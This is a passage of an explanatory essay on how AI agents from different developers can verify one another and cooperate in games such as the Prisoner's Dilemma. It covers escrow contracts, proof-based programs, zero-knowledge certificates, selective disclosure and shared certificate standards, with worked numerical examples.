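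The proof assumes that the *oracle*, the component that supplies the attestations, is truthful. Ondras states this assumption in the code and includes one simple oracle that satisfies it and another that doesn't. The hardware attestation and signed credentials that a real oracle might use exist only as a design sketch.

The same rule would make cooperation weakly dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. Attesting "cooperate" would earn 2 or 0, and attesting "defect" would always earn 0. But an owner who found a way around the wrapper would get 3 instead of 2, while a hunter who expects the others to hunt stag has no such reason to cheat. Two charities in a Prisoner's Dilemma would therefore need much stronger enforcement than the hunters, and Ondras's theorem covers only stag hunts.

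### A short proof attached to each action

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to each action. The recipient checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails. This doesn't require an Airlock, and the recipient doesn't have to inspect the agent or repeat its computation.

The method turns a policy into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. The equation *t* = *u* becomes (*t* − *u*)², which is 0 only if *t* and *u* are equal. "And" becomes addition, since a sum of non-negative terms is 0 only if every term is 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, since a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

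For example, suppose B should cooperate with exactly those counterparts that pass a test for *P*. Let *x* be 1 if B cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let *y* be 1 if the counterpart passes and 0 if it fails. The policy is "*y* = 0 or *x* = 1, and *y* = 1 or *x* = 0", which becomes

*y*²(*x* − 1)² + (*y* − 1)²*x*².

If the counterpart passes and B cooperates, this value is 0, so B has followed the policy. If B defects instead, the value is 1, and B can't produce a valid certificate.

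B could still cheat by entering *y* = 0 for a counterpart that passed, so the policy has to cover the steps of the test as well as its result. Gabbay shows how to do this using powers of 2. To certify that 2² = 4, the agent fills in a table with one column each for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. Each column after the first points to the one it builds on. A table with only the last column fails, even though its answer is correct, because the column for 2¹ is missing.

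The table for a real policy could be enormous, so the agent sends a short cryptographic proof that it has a table for which the formula comes to 0. The certificate also identifies the policy, the action and the settings of the proof system. A zero-knowledge proof lets the agent hide private data in the table.

This is a proposal, and Gabbay says the remaining work includes building a practical compiler and measuring how much computation the proofs take. He also notes that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was good, or that the program that translated it into arithmetic had no bugs.

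Certificates of this kind protect the recipient from actions it can refuse, such as an invoice or a software update. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harm usually comes from the other agent's failure to act. If A sends its gift first and B is a DefectBot, B sends nothing back, so A has no certificate to reject. To prevent this, somebody has to hold A's gift until B's arrives.

### Which cooperation policies can become contracts

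An Airlock could do that for the two charities. Each deposits its gift, and the Airlock releases both once it has them, or returns a lone gift at the deadline. With the payoffs used throughout, each charity gets 2 if both deposit and 0 otherwise. Ciliberto and colleagues cover only contracts with one acting agent and leave those with several to a second paper, but this exchange may already fit, since a single call could release both gifts.

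A doesn't need a recogniser for B's scheme here, or a declaration from B. B could be a DupocBot, a neural network or a DefectBot. At worst, DefectBot signs the contract and then does nothing, and A gets its gift back. But A can't use its money in the meantime, so an owner who signs many contracts and never acts could still be a nuisance.

A and B have to accept the same contract and the same enforcer, but they don't have to recognise each other's programs. This is easier than matching programs in one respect, because an agent can sign a contract that somebody else wrote without changing its own code. But if A accepts only one standard contract and B only another, both get 0, just as two CliqueBots with different comments do. They may also disagree about the terms. If A proposes the split that gives it 2.4 and B insists on an even split, even a perfect enforcer can't help, because they have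 no agreed contract to enforce.

AI agents do seem able to settle on a contract when they have a procedure for it. In an experiment that Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes, six language models played social dilemmas with and without various aids to cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the result of universal defection and 1 that of full cooperation, the averages were:

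| Aid to cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that chooses for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| A contract with payments that depend on each player's actions | 0.80 |

Tewolde cautions that the strong results for contracts and mediators may be partly due to the procedure, in which the models proposed options and voted for one. Strangers on the internet can't vote this way unless a platform lets them. The experiment also assumed that contracts would be enforced, so it shows that models can use contracts but not that anyone can enforce them.

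The enforcer also needs to be checked. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, lists limited privacy, limited integrity and strategic behaviour by the mediator among the weaknesses of existing commitment devices. For example, an Airlock's host could favour one side by delaying the other's calls until the deadline passes. The clauses would still hold, but the delayed side would go unpaid.

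A contract can replace a conditional policy if the enforcer can observe the condition and control the action. Many policies fail one of these tests:

| Policy | Can a contract replace it? |
|---|---|
| "I give if you give" | Yes, because the Airlock can hold both gifts |
| "I match gifts from any charity with *P*, up to €10,000" | Yes, if the owner locks up €10,000 in advance and the Airlock can check *P* |
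| "I share my data if you don't pass it on" | Only if the data never leaves the Airlock |
| "I won't bid against you if you don't bid against me" | Only if the enforcer controls every account through which either owner could bid |
| "I cooperate if your program would cooperate with mine", between agents that have no contact | No, because they have nowhere to sign or deposit anything |

An ordinary declaration can let a charity make the matching offer while locking up less money. To make the offer separately on 20 platforms, each with its own Airlock, a charity has to lock up €200,000, even if it expects to pay out only €10,000 in total. A certified program with access to one account could make the offer on all 20 platforms without locking up any money, but the other charities would have to trust the certificate.

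Agents that never meet on a shared system can't use a contract. Suppose two rescue drones from different companies lose radio contact during a search. Each could use some fuel to mark hazards that the other will fly past later, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and raise the other's by 3. If both drones are DupocBots with large enough search limits, and each carries a copy of the other's program, both would mark the hazards. Their owners could have signed a contract before the flight, but no Airlock can make a drone spend fuel while it is out of contact. Each drone has to rely on what it can establish about the other's program, or on a certificate received before the radio failed.

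## How much a certificate must reveal for cooperation to hold

A drone that carries only a certificate of its counterpart's program has less information than one that carries a copy of the code. The counterpart's owner may be able to change the program without changing the certificate. Whether the drones can still cooperate depends on what kinds of program changes the certificate would reveal.

### Playing on a belief

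Duclaux and colleagues study this situation, which they call *partial transparency*. The owners choose from a fixed list of programs, but each program receives a belief about its counterpart instead of the counterpart's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program on the list, and a fixed rule determines it from the program the other owner submitted. If the rule always puts probability 1 on the true program, the game is the familiar one with open source code. If the rule produces the same belief whatever the other owner submits, the programs learn nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing "cooperate" or "defect" in the original game.

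Certificates lie between these extremes. If A learns only that B holds a certain certificate, then as far as A knows, B could be any program that can hold it.

DupocBot needs a small change to work with beliefs. The adapted version searches separately for a proof that each possible counterpart would cooperate. It then adds up the probabilities of the counterparts with proofs, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its *caution*. Suppose A runs this version and believes that B is DupocBot with probability 0.7 and DefectBot with probability 0.3. A cooperates if its caution is 0.6 but defects if it is 0.8. Unlike the original, the adapted program can be exploited, because at caution 0.6 A gets −1 whenever B turns out to be DefectBot.

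### Changes that nobody can see

An owner has *undetectable deviations* if they can always change what their program does without changing what the other side sees. More exactly, for any program the owner might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, the list must contain a program that takes that action on that belief and looks the same to the other side as the original.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both owners have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.

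1. Let *x* be the best action for A's owner against *b*.
2. A's owner can switch to a program that looks the same to B and plays *x* on the belief that A receives.
3. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*.
4. A's owner now gets the payoff of *x* against *b*. The original pair was an equilibrium, so this is no improvement, and *a* was already a best reply to *b*.
5. The same argument applies to B's owner, so *a* and *b* are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

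Conversely, if *a* and *b* are a Nash equilibrium of the original game, one owner can submit a program that always plays *a* and the other a program that always plays *b*. Neither program's action depends on the information it receives, so neither owner can gain by switching programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if just one owner can deviate undetectably. Steps 1 to 4 show that this owner's program defects. The other owner can get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so they won't accept −1. Cooperation therefore fails if either owner's certificate is worthless, however good the other's is.

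### Which certificates rule the deviation out

Suppose A runs CertificateBot, which cooperates with every program that holds a certain certificate and defects on all others. The certificate could be an identity certificate, such as a signed agent card, which any program can hold. Or it could be a sound proof that the program cooperates with every holder of the same certificate, as in the ChecksOut scheme. The table shows what B's owner gets from four programs in each case:

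| B's program | With an identity certificate | With a proof of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| CertificateBot | Holds it, gets 2 | Holds it, gets 2 |
| CooperateBot | Holds it, gets 2 | Holds it, gets 2 |
| SelectiveBot, which cooperates with every holder except CertificateBot | Holds it, gets 3 | Cannot hold it, gets 0 |
| DefectBot | Holds it, gets 3 | Cannot hold it, gets 0 |

With the identity certificate, B's owner gains by replacing CertificateBot with DefectBot, and A can't see the difference. A certificate that names a scheme is no better if defectors can use the same name. With the proof, the two programs that would have earned 3 lose the certificate, so A defects on them. (A forged proof puts B's owner back in the middle column.)

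A still can't tell whether B is CertificateBot or CooperateBot, but it doesn't need to, because both cooperate. A's owner might be tempted to defect in the hope that B is CooperateBot, which is a reason for the certificate to also include a protection claim.

A certificate based on tests may rule out very little. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an owner can change what a program does on every input outside the test set without the other side noticing.

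### An experiment with blurred information

Duclaux and colleagues also computed what happens as information gradually improves. They used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and gave each one imprecise information about its counterpart, so that similar programs were hard to tell apart. They measured similarity in two ways. The *behavioural* measure counts how many of the eight programs are treated differently by the two being compared. The *syntactic* measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the code.

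For example, suppose each difference in behaviour divides a program's probability by about 2.7. A program facing DupocBot then assigns 67% probability to its opponent being DupocBot, 9% to each of three similar programs, 3% to DefectBot, and about 2% to the other three combined. DupocBot cooperates with only three programs on the list, including itself, and their combined probability is 77%. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate at caution 0.7 and defect at caution 0.8.

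*Transparency* here means the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal supplies 1.44 bits on average.

They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at several levels of caution, and listed all the equilibria at each point. They also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it earns more than the average, a process called *replicator dynamics*. The lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium was:

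| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. At caution 0.8 with the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges under the behavioural signal, where they cycle and both players cooperate in about a fifth of matches. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at full transparency, so only the simulations suggest that populations would reach the cooperative one.

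Some pairings depend on the open question about short contradictions, and the thresholds assume that DupocBot fails to find its proof in those cases. If DupocBot does find the proof, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

These numbers are a poor guide to what a certificate must reveal, because they measure how well A can identify B. Three of the eight programs cooperate with one another: CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot, which does whatever its counterpart would do against CooperateBot. If exactly these three can get a certificate, learning whether B has one gives A only 0.95 bits, a transparency of 0.32. Yet two DupocBots then cooperate even at caution 1, where the similarity signals required full transparency. Neither owner gains by switching programs, since the other certified programs also cooperate and DupocBot defects against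 the uncertified ones.

Now suppose that every program has its own certificate, except that DupocBot and DefectBot share one. Transparency is 0.92, but two DupocBots can no longer sustain cooperation, because either owner could submit DefectBot unnoticed.

Similarity can also be misleading. By the behavioural measure, DupocBot is closer to DefectBot (three differences) than to CooperateBot (five). The syntactic measure is easy to game. An owner can change one word in DupocBot so that it defects when it finds a proof of cooperation. The program then defects on everyone, although its code is almost the same. The list of eight contains no such program, but a real owner could easily write one.

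### Proving a claim about hidden code

A only needs to know certain things about B, so B's owner could try to hide the rest. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping a neural network's weights secret because they are valuable property, help attackers find weaknesses, and can leak training data. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects to conditional commitments partly because revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

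A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, use such proofs to show that a secret program meets a public specification. For B, the procedure would be:

1. B's owner publishes a *commitment* to B's code, a number computed from the code and a random number. Nobody can work out the code from it, and the owner can't later find a different program that fits.
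2. The owner finds a proof that the code satisfies the claim.
3. The owner converts this into a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a program that fits this commitment and satisfies this claim".
4. A checks the zero-knowledge proof against the commitment and the claim.

A small example shows how somebody can prove that they know a secret without revealing it. Powers and their products are replaced by their remainders after division by 23. The owner's secret is 7, and the owner publishes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. The owner then picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. A replies with a random challenge, 3. The owner answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which can be reduced to 4 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. A checks that 2⁴ = 16 matches 9 × 13³, which also leaves 16.

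The random 5 hides the 7 in the answer. Someone who didn't know the 7 could prepare an answer for one challenge but not for the others. With numbers this small, A could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use very large ones. They also usually compute the challenge from a digest of the earlier messages, so the owner can write the proof once and send it to everyone. A proof about a program combines many steps like this one.

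Berrang and colleagues tested two methods, mainly on the messages two computers exchange to open a connection. One method lists every state the program can be in, and could handle about 4,000 states within two hours. The other uses formulas that describe many states at once, and could handle about 2 million in the same time. A small cooperation module that looks up a few facts about its counterpart might fit within these limits, but DupocBot's proof search would not.

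Neural networks are harder. Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, which proves that small changes to one particular input don't change a hidden network's answer, though the network's layout stays public. Such a proof might show that B still cooperates with A when A's description changes slightly, but it wouldn't cover a different counterpart. The largest network they tested has 2.9 million weights, while an earlier system could handle only about 100. They timed the protocols without the hiding step, which they expect to increase the running time by only a small constant factor.

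For large language models, researchers have concentrated on proving single runs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for one such system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights:

| What the proof shows | Size of the example | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret program meets a specification (states listed) | 256 states | 0.4 s | 0.07 s |
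| The same claim (formulas) | 256 states | 1 minute | 10 s |
| Small changes to one input don't change the answer | 2.9 million weights | 226 s | 10 s |
| A model produced this output from this input | 7 billion weights | 388 s | 2.4 s |

The first two rows leave out several seconds of preparation. A six-minute wait would hardly matter to two charities, and splitting the work among machines could shorten it. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately, so many machines can work at once. Each layer's proof is about 7 kilobytes. The paper that timed zkLLM also proposes a much faster method, whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check. But these proofs contain some of the model's weights, so they don't suit an owner who wants to keep all the weights secret.

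The bigger problem is that a proof of a single run covers only that run. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes such a proof as showing that the prover ran a certain program on a certain input and got a certain output. A would learn that B's committed network chose "cooperate" in this match, without having to trust B's hardware. A would not learn what B would have done if A's owner had submitted DefectBot, and A's owner has a reason to cooperate only if B would have defected in that case. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers more inputs by proving that committed weights reach a stated result on a public set of test texts, but B could still behave differently on inputs outside that set.

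The claim about B's code stays public even when the code is hidden. Berrang and colleagues warn that if this public specification fits only one program, anyone can reconstruct that program from it, however good the cryptography is. B's owner can keep more secret by making a vaguer claim, but it must still be specific enough that no defector could satisfy it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how to commit to hidden rules so that the players find out if the outcome departs from them. A could hold B to such rules afterwards, but would need a proof of some of their properties to know in advance whether to cooperate.

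### Choosing what to show

A certificate may also contain facts that A doesn't need, such as the owner's name or B's other clients. With *selective disclosure*, B's owner reveals only some of the certificate's fields. In a simple version, the certifier combines each field with a different random number, computes a digest of the result, and signs the list of digests. To reveal one field, B's owner sends it to A along with its random number. A recomputes the digest and checks it against the signed list. The random numbers keep A from testing guesses about the hidden fields against their digests.

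Withholding the owner's name is harmless, but an owner who can choose which evidence to show may also hide bad results. Suppose 30% of applicants are honest and always pass an examination, while the other 70% are defectors who pass half the time. If everyone takes one examination, 46% of certificates are true, and A averages 0.38 by accepting them. If defectors can secretly take five independent examinations and show only a pass, 97% of them get a certificate. Only 31% of certificates are then true, which is below the one third that A needs. A should therefore refuse them all, and honest owners get 0 as well.

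*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who announces one test but can privately run more and reveal only some of the results. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by choosing which results to reveal, the sender can't do as well as if it could commit to running only the announced test. Honest owners therefore have a reason to want certifiers to record every application, including the failures.

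Even truthful disclosure can cause problems. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in some equilibria, a party that can show evidence may end up worse off than if it had none. For example, once certificates exist, A may distrust B for not showing one. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which one player raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 by truthfully revealing part of its plan, which changes the other player's move. A should keep in mind that B's owner chose which true claims to certify.

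### Disclosing only to those who will cooperate

Sometimes cooperation requires an agent to reveal information that others could use against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

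For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 or 0.2 from fighting and rejects anything less. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and expects 0.2 from the war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.68. It therefore offers 0.2, and country 2 goes to war if it is strong.

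Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. If country 2 would lose another 0.3 from an attack there, letting the inspectors in would leave it with 0.3 instead of 0.6. So it keeps them out, and the war happens even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

The remedy is *conditional disclosure*. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself not to attack and to give a strong country 2 a share of 0.65. A strong country 2 then gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.35 instead of 0.2. A weak country 2 still gets 0.2.

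DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this to any number of players. Each player submits a device that inspects the other devices. If they are all the expected ones, it discloses the player's information and plays its part of the agreed outcome. Otherwise it punishes the deviating player and withholds the information from that player. The players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it would expect if the others punished it without revealing their information. Earlier results without verified disclosure also required that nobody gain by lying about their private information. That condition is unnecessary here because players can only reveal the truth or stay silent.

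Like CliqueBot, these devices recognise only exact matches. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend ε-grounded FairBot to games with private information. Their program usually simulates the others and discloses its information if they would disclose theirs and keep to the agreement. With a small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates without simulating further. All the programs share random numbers, so they stop simulating at the same depth and the simulations don't multiply without end. An owner who deviates can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With *u* = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.06.

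Program-reading creates a new problem here, because B's code may contain the information B wants to withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the policy and the private information in separate modules, so that B can show the policy without revealing the private information. They also describe a sealed environment where copies of the agents read each other's full code and send out only their decisions. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent refused to disclose, the environment deletes all its contents.

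They acknowledge that current AI systems can't make commitments of this kind. They also warn that agents from different developers may be unable to verify each other's devices, in which case neither would disclose anything, even though both would have kept the agreement.

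## Whether certificates reduce the work of recognition

Agents from different developers miss out on cooperation whenever they can't verify each other's policies, and the amount to verify grows with the population. Suppose 40 agents use a total of six cooperation schemes, and every owner is willing to cooperate with users of all six.

### Counting recognisers and proofs

If each agent analyses its counterparts' code, it needs one recogniser per scheme, so the 40 agents need 40 × 6 = 240 recognisers. When somebody invents a seventh scheme, all 40 owners have to update their agents, which brings the total to 280. Until an owner updates their agent, it defects against every agent that uses the new scheme.

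If certificates are written in a common language, each agent carries a proof checker and a list of accepted properties. The designer of a scheme publishes a proof that all the scheme's members have one of these properties, and each owner proves that their own program is a member. When a new scheme appears, the other owners don't have to update anything or even know about it.

| | Own recognisers | Certificates in one language |
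|---|---|---|
| Recognisers or checkers installed | 240 | 40 |
| Proofs about schemes | 0 | 6 |
| Proofs that a program belongs to a scheme | 0 | 40 |
| Extra work for a seventh scheme | 40 updates | 1 proof, plus 1 for each program that adopts it |

This comparison overstates the advantage of certificates, because owners can share recognisers too. Somebody could write six of them and publish them as a library, and automatic updates could deliver the seventh. But A would have to trust every recogniser in the library, because a faulty one may accept a defector. With certificates, A can accept any number of new schemes without trusting any more code, because a faulty proof fails the check.

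Certificates also avoid repeated analysis. If each of the 40 agents analyses the other 39, they do 1,560 analyses in total. Suppose each analysis takes an hour, while checking a proof takes almost no time. Certificates then save work if owners spend an average of less than 39 hours each on their proofs. With only two agents, the limit would be one hour. Owners could share the results of their analyses instead, but everyone who relied on a shared result would have to trust whoever signed it.

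One proof is enough for the seventh scheme only if its members have a property that is already on the lists. CliqueBots, for example, defect on everyone else's programs, so no proof can make them acceptable to the other agents. If a new scheme needs a new property, all 40 owners have to decide whether to add it, and accepting the scheme again takes 40 updates.

### What the owners have to share

A common certificate language consists of a logic, a formal model of how programs run and what game they play, and definitions of the accepted properties. Agreeing on a proof checker settles only a small part of this.

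Several projects have formalised cooperating programs in Lean, so the same kernel can check all their proofs. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that one of these libraries, by A. M. Berns, lets programs search for proofs of any length, while their own library limits the search. PrudentBot is known to cooperate with its own copy only if proofs can have any length, so A can't use a valid proof about the unlimited version to predict what a real PrudentBot will do.

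Even a trivial convention can affect whether proofs carry over from one system to another. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but the axioms don't specify which is which. Suppose a rival system fixes "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0. Proofs from the first system carry over to the rival with an extra line or two, because the first system's axiom follows from the rival's fixed numbers, but the rival's proofs don't carry back if they use the fact that "cooperate" is 1.

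The symbol-swapping argument that settled how DupocBot plays against CupodBot also fails in the rival system, because the swap would turn a true axiom into a false one. The outcome would then be a theorem in one system and an open problem in the other until somebody found another argument.

Languages can also model the game differently. One might count a program that runs out of time as defecting, while another might cancel the match. If CooperateBot's opponent runs out of time, CooperateBot's owner gets −1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

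### Two definitions of "cooperates with cooperators"

Owners who share a logic and a model may still define the accepted property differently. Consider two definitions, each of which refers to its own certificate in the way ChecksOut does:

- *Lenient*: the program cooperates with every holder of the lenient certificate.
- *Strict*: the program cooperates with every holder of the strict certificate and defects on everyone else.

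Both are reasonable ways to make "cooperates with cooperators" exact. The strict version adds a refusal claim, which some owners will want because it denies any benefit to programs that cooperate with defectors. Yet no program can hold both certificates:

1. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it qualifies for the lenient certificate.
2. Every lenient holder must therefore cooperate with CooperateBot.
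3. CooperateBot doesn't qualify for the strict certificate, because it cooperates with DefectBot, which has no certificate.
4. Every strict holder must therefore defect on CooperateBot.

Suppose A holds the lenient certificate and B holds the strict one. A translation proof that let A accept B's certificate would have to show that every strict holder cooperates with A. That claim is false, because A has no strict certificate and the strict definition requires B to defect against any agent without one. If A's owner accepted the strict certificate anyway, A would get −1. The two groups can cooperate only if one of them changes its definition, for instance if the strict owners drop the refusal claim.

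Published programs already differ in whether they cooperate with CooperateBot. In Duclaux and colleagues' library, TitForTatBot and EBot each cooperate with their own copies, but only TitForTatBot cooperates with CooperateBot. When the two meet, EBot cooperates and TitForTatBot defects, because TitForTatBot copies what its counterpart would do against CooperateBot, and EBot would defect.

FairBot and PrudentBot also treat CooperateBot differently, but they cooperate with each other because neither checks how the other treats CooperateBot. Badly chosen definitions can therefore prevent cooperation between agents that would have cooperated if they had analysed each other's code.

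### Rival certificate languages

Now suppose the 40 agents split evenly among four certificate languages. Of the 780 possible pairs, only 180 (23%) share a language. If the definitions are compatible, the owners have several ways to connect the rest:

| Remedy | Checkers installed | Proofs about schemes | Proofs of membership | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent installs all four checkers | 160 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
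| Owners and designers prove everything in all four languages | 40 | 24 | 160 | 0 |
| Somebody translates between every two languages | 40 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| Somebody translates to and from one central language | 40 | 6 | 40 | 6 |

Translating directly between every pair of *m* languages takes *m*(*m* − 1) translations, because each works in only one direction. Using one of the languages as a hub takes 2(*m* − 1). For ten languages, the hub reduces the number from 90 to 18.

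The first remedy saves no installations if there are as many languages as schemes. Six languages would require 40 × 6 = 240 checkers, the same as the number of recognisers the agents started with.

A translation from language 1 to language 2 has to establish three things:

1. Every program makes the same choices in both models, against every counterpart and under the same time limit.
2. Every program with an accepted property in language 1 has an accepted property in language 2.
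3. The logic of language 2 can either prove the axioms of language 1 or prove that their relevant consequences are true.

The third condition may hold in only one direction. If the logic of language 1 is stronger and can prove that language 2 is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem the logic of language 2 cannot prove that language 1 is consistent. Agents that use language 2 could then check certificates from language 1 only if their owners added an axiom.

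Software could do the routine part of a translation by rewriting each proof line by line. A wouldn't have to trust this software, because A's own checker would verify the result. But that check wouldn't establish that the rewritten statement still describes the real program B, so the first condition needs its own proof.

### Agent credentials have not yet converged

Nobody has a record of how cooperation certificates spread, but credentials for agents' identities and permissions are a useful comparison. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) warn that vendors may develop proprietary identity systems for agents. Developers would then have to build a separate integration for each system, and each system would have its own security model. Sharif points out that a service may be able to verify agents from one framework but not from another, because the agents sign their actions in different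 formats.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) brings together technology companies to develop security guidance. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) lists several kinds of credential, including short-lived identities for running software, access tokens, decentralised identifiers and keys kept in protected hardware. It recommends different kinds for different levels of risk, so some of this variety is deliberate.

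CoSAI describes how companies can handle agents from outside the organisation by registering known agents in advance or by checking signed claims with each request. It warns that relying only on registries does not scale to open settings; a CliqueBot that cooperates only with agents on a list fails there for the same reason.

CoSAI is also drafting a common standard, the Open Delegation & Identity Standard, to connect an agent to whoever it represents, the authority it has received and the particular copy that is acting. Developers demonstrated two early implementations at a CoSAI working session in August 2026 (CoSAI, 2026). The draft extends existing technologies such as OAuth, a widely used system for granting software limited access to an account. Another 2026 draft, hosted by the IETF, also builds on OAuth and avoids defining new protocols (IETF, 2026).

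The overlap suggests that these formats could converge even though the proposals compete. But agreeing on how to express "this agent may spend €500" is easier than agreeing on a definition of cooperation. Two owners' credentials could share a format while one states the lenient property and the other the strict one.

A powerful platform might speed up the adoption of a common certificate language. Sharif argues that HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, became nearly universal only when browsers, cloud providers and authorities issuing free certificates drove its adoption. A marketplace for agents could similarly admit only those with certificates in one language. That would reduce *m* to 1 within the marketplace, but its operator would also decide what counts as cooperation there.

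### How passports got a shared directory

In border control, a shared system replaced many pairwise arrangements. An electronic passport has a chip with the holder's data and a digital signature from the issuing country. To verify the signature, border officers in other countries need the issuing country's public keys and its lists of revoked certificates. If countries exchange these in pairs, 8 countries need 56 exchanges and 188 countries need 35,156 (DerMarkar, 2025, *Public Key Directory*).

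The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, opened a central directory in 2007. Each country now needs only two exchanges, presumably an upload and a download, so 8 countries need 16 and 188 need 376. The directory had 110 participants in June 2026 (ICAO, 2026).

Joining ICAO's Public Key Directory (PKD) costs $15,900, and the annual fee for 2026 is $18,421.85, according to ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026). San Marino pays the same annual fee as the United States. Fees have fallen as membership has grown. DerMarkar gives an annual fee of $39,900 for 2016, based on 45 participants, so early members paid more for access to fewer countries' keys.

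The directory hasn't removed the need to establish trust in person. Each country's other keys depend on its root certificate, which the country must deliver by secure diplomatic means, or by email if the recipient confirms the contents through a separate channel. ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 24 ceremonies for importing root keys in 2025. In 13 of them, a representative brought the key to Montreal.

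ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that some entries also deviate slightly from the specification. The directory kept nonconforming certificates in a separate section until 2021, when it stopped because it isn't a regulator. Countries can also download the data for free without joining, though this usually involves manual work. Most countries still combine the directory with bilateral exchanges, according to ICAO's *Access to CSCA and DS Certificates*.

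Passports had two advantages that cooperation certificates lack. ICAO already set the standard for travel documents, while agents have no equivalent body. A passport's digital signature also only has to show that a country issued the document and that nobody has altered it, since each country still decides whom to admit, whereas a cooperation certificate has to support the decision whether to cooperate.

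### Who pays for the proofs

When A analyses B's code, the work falls on A's owner. Certificates shift most of that work to B's owner, who has to produce the proof. This helps an owner with little computing power who only needs to check certificates, but it can hurt a small developer who needs to obtain one.

Suppose the cost of a certificate is equivalent to 1,000 points of payoff, and the certificate raises B's payoff from 0 to 2 per match. B's owner then needs 500 matches to recover the cost. An agent that plays 100 matches a day recovers it in five days, but a small charity with 20 matches a year needs 25 years. If only a tenth of counterparts check certificates, the owner needs 5,000 matches. The first owners to buy certificates therefore gain the least from them, like the directory's early members.

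AI may reduce the work of writing proofs for ordinary strategies, as the 40 automatic proofs in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* suggest. But an owner whose program resembles the five cases the AI system failed to prove would still need an expert or a simpler strategy.

Small developers could also use a published cooperation module that already has a proof. They would install it unchanged and let it decide whether their private agent cooperates. This costs very little, but the developer has to accept the module's policy, since adding even one condition could invalidate the proof. If most small developers chose the same module, comparing the modules' text would work almost as well as checking a certificate. These developers could all cooperate, but only owners who could afford new proofs could set their own terms.

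Free certificates helped HTTPS spread, and a charity or public body could offer free certificates for agents too. But an authority that certifies websites typically only has to confirm that the applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. If an agent's owner doesn't pay for a proof about a new cooperation policy, someone else has to.

Small developers may still be better off with certificates. An unknown developer with a new scheme would otherwise have to persuade 39 other owners to install a recogniser for it. With a common language, the developer can gain acceptance by producing a proof, without anyone's permission.

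### What kind of problem remains

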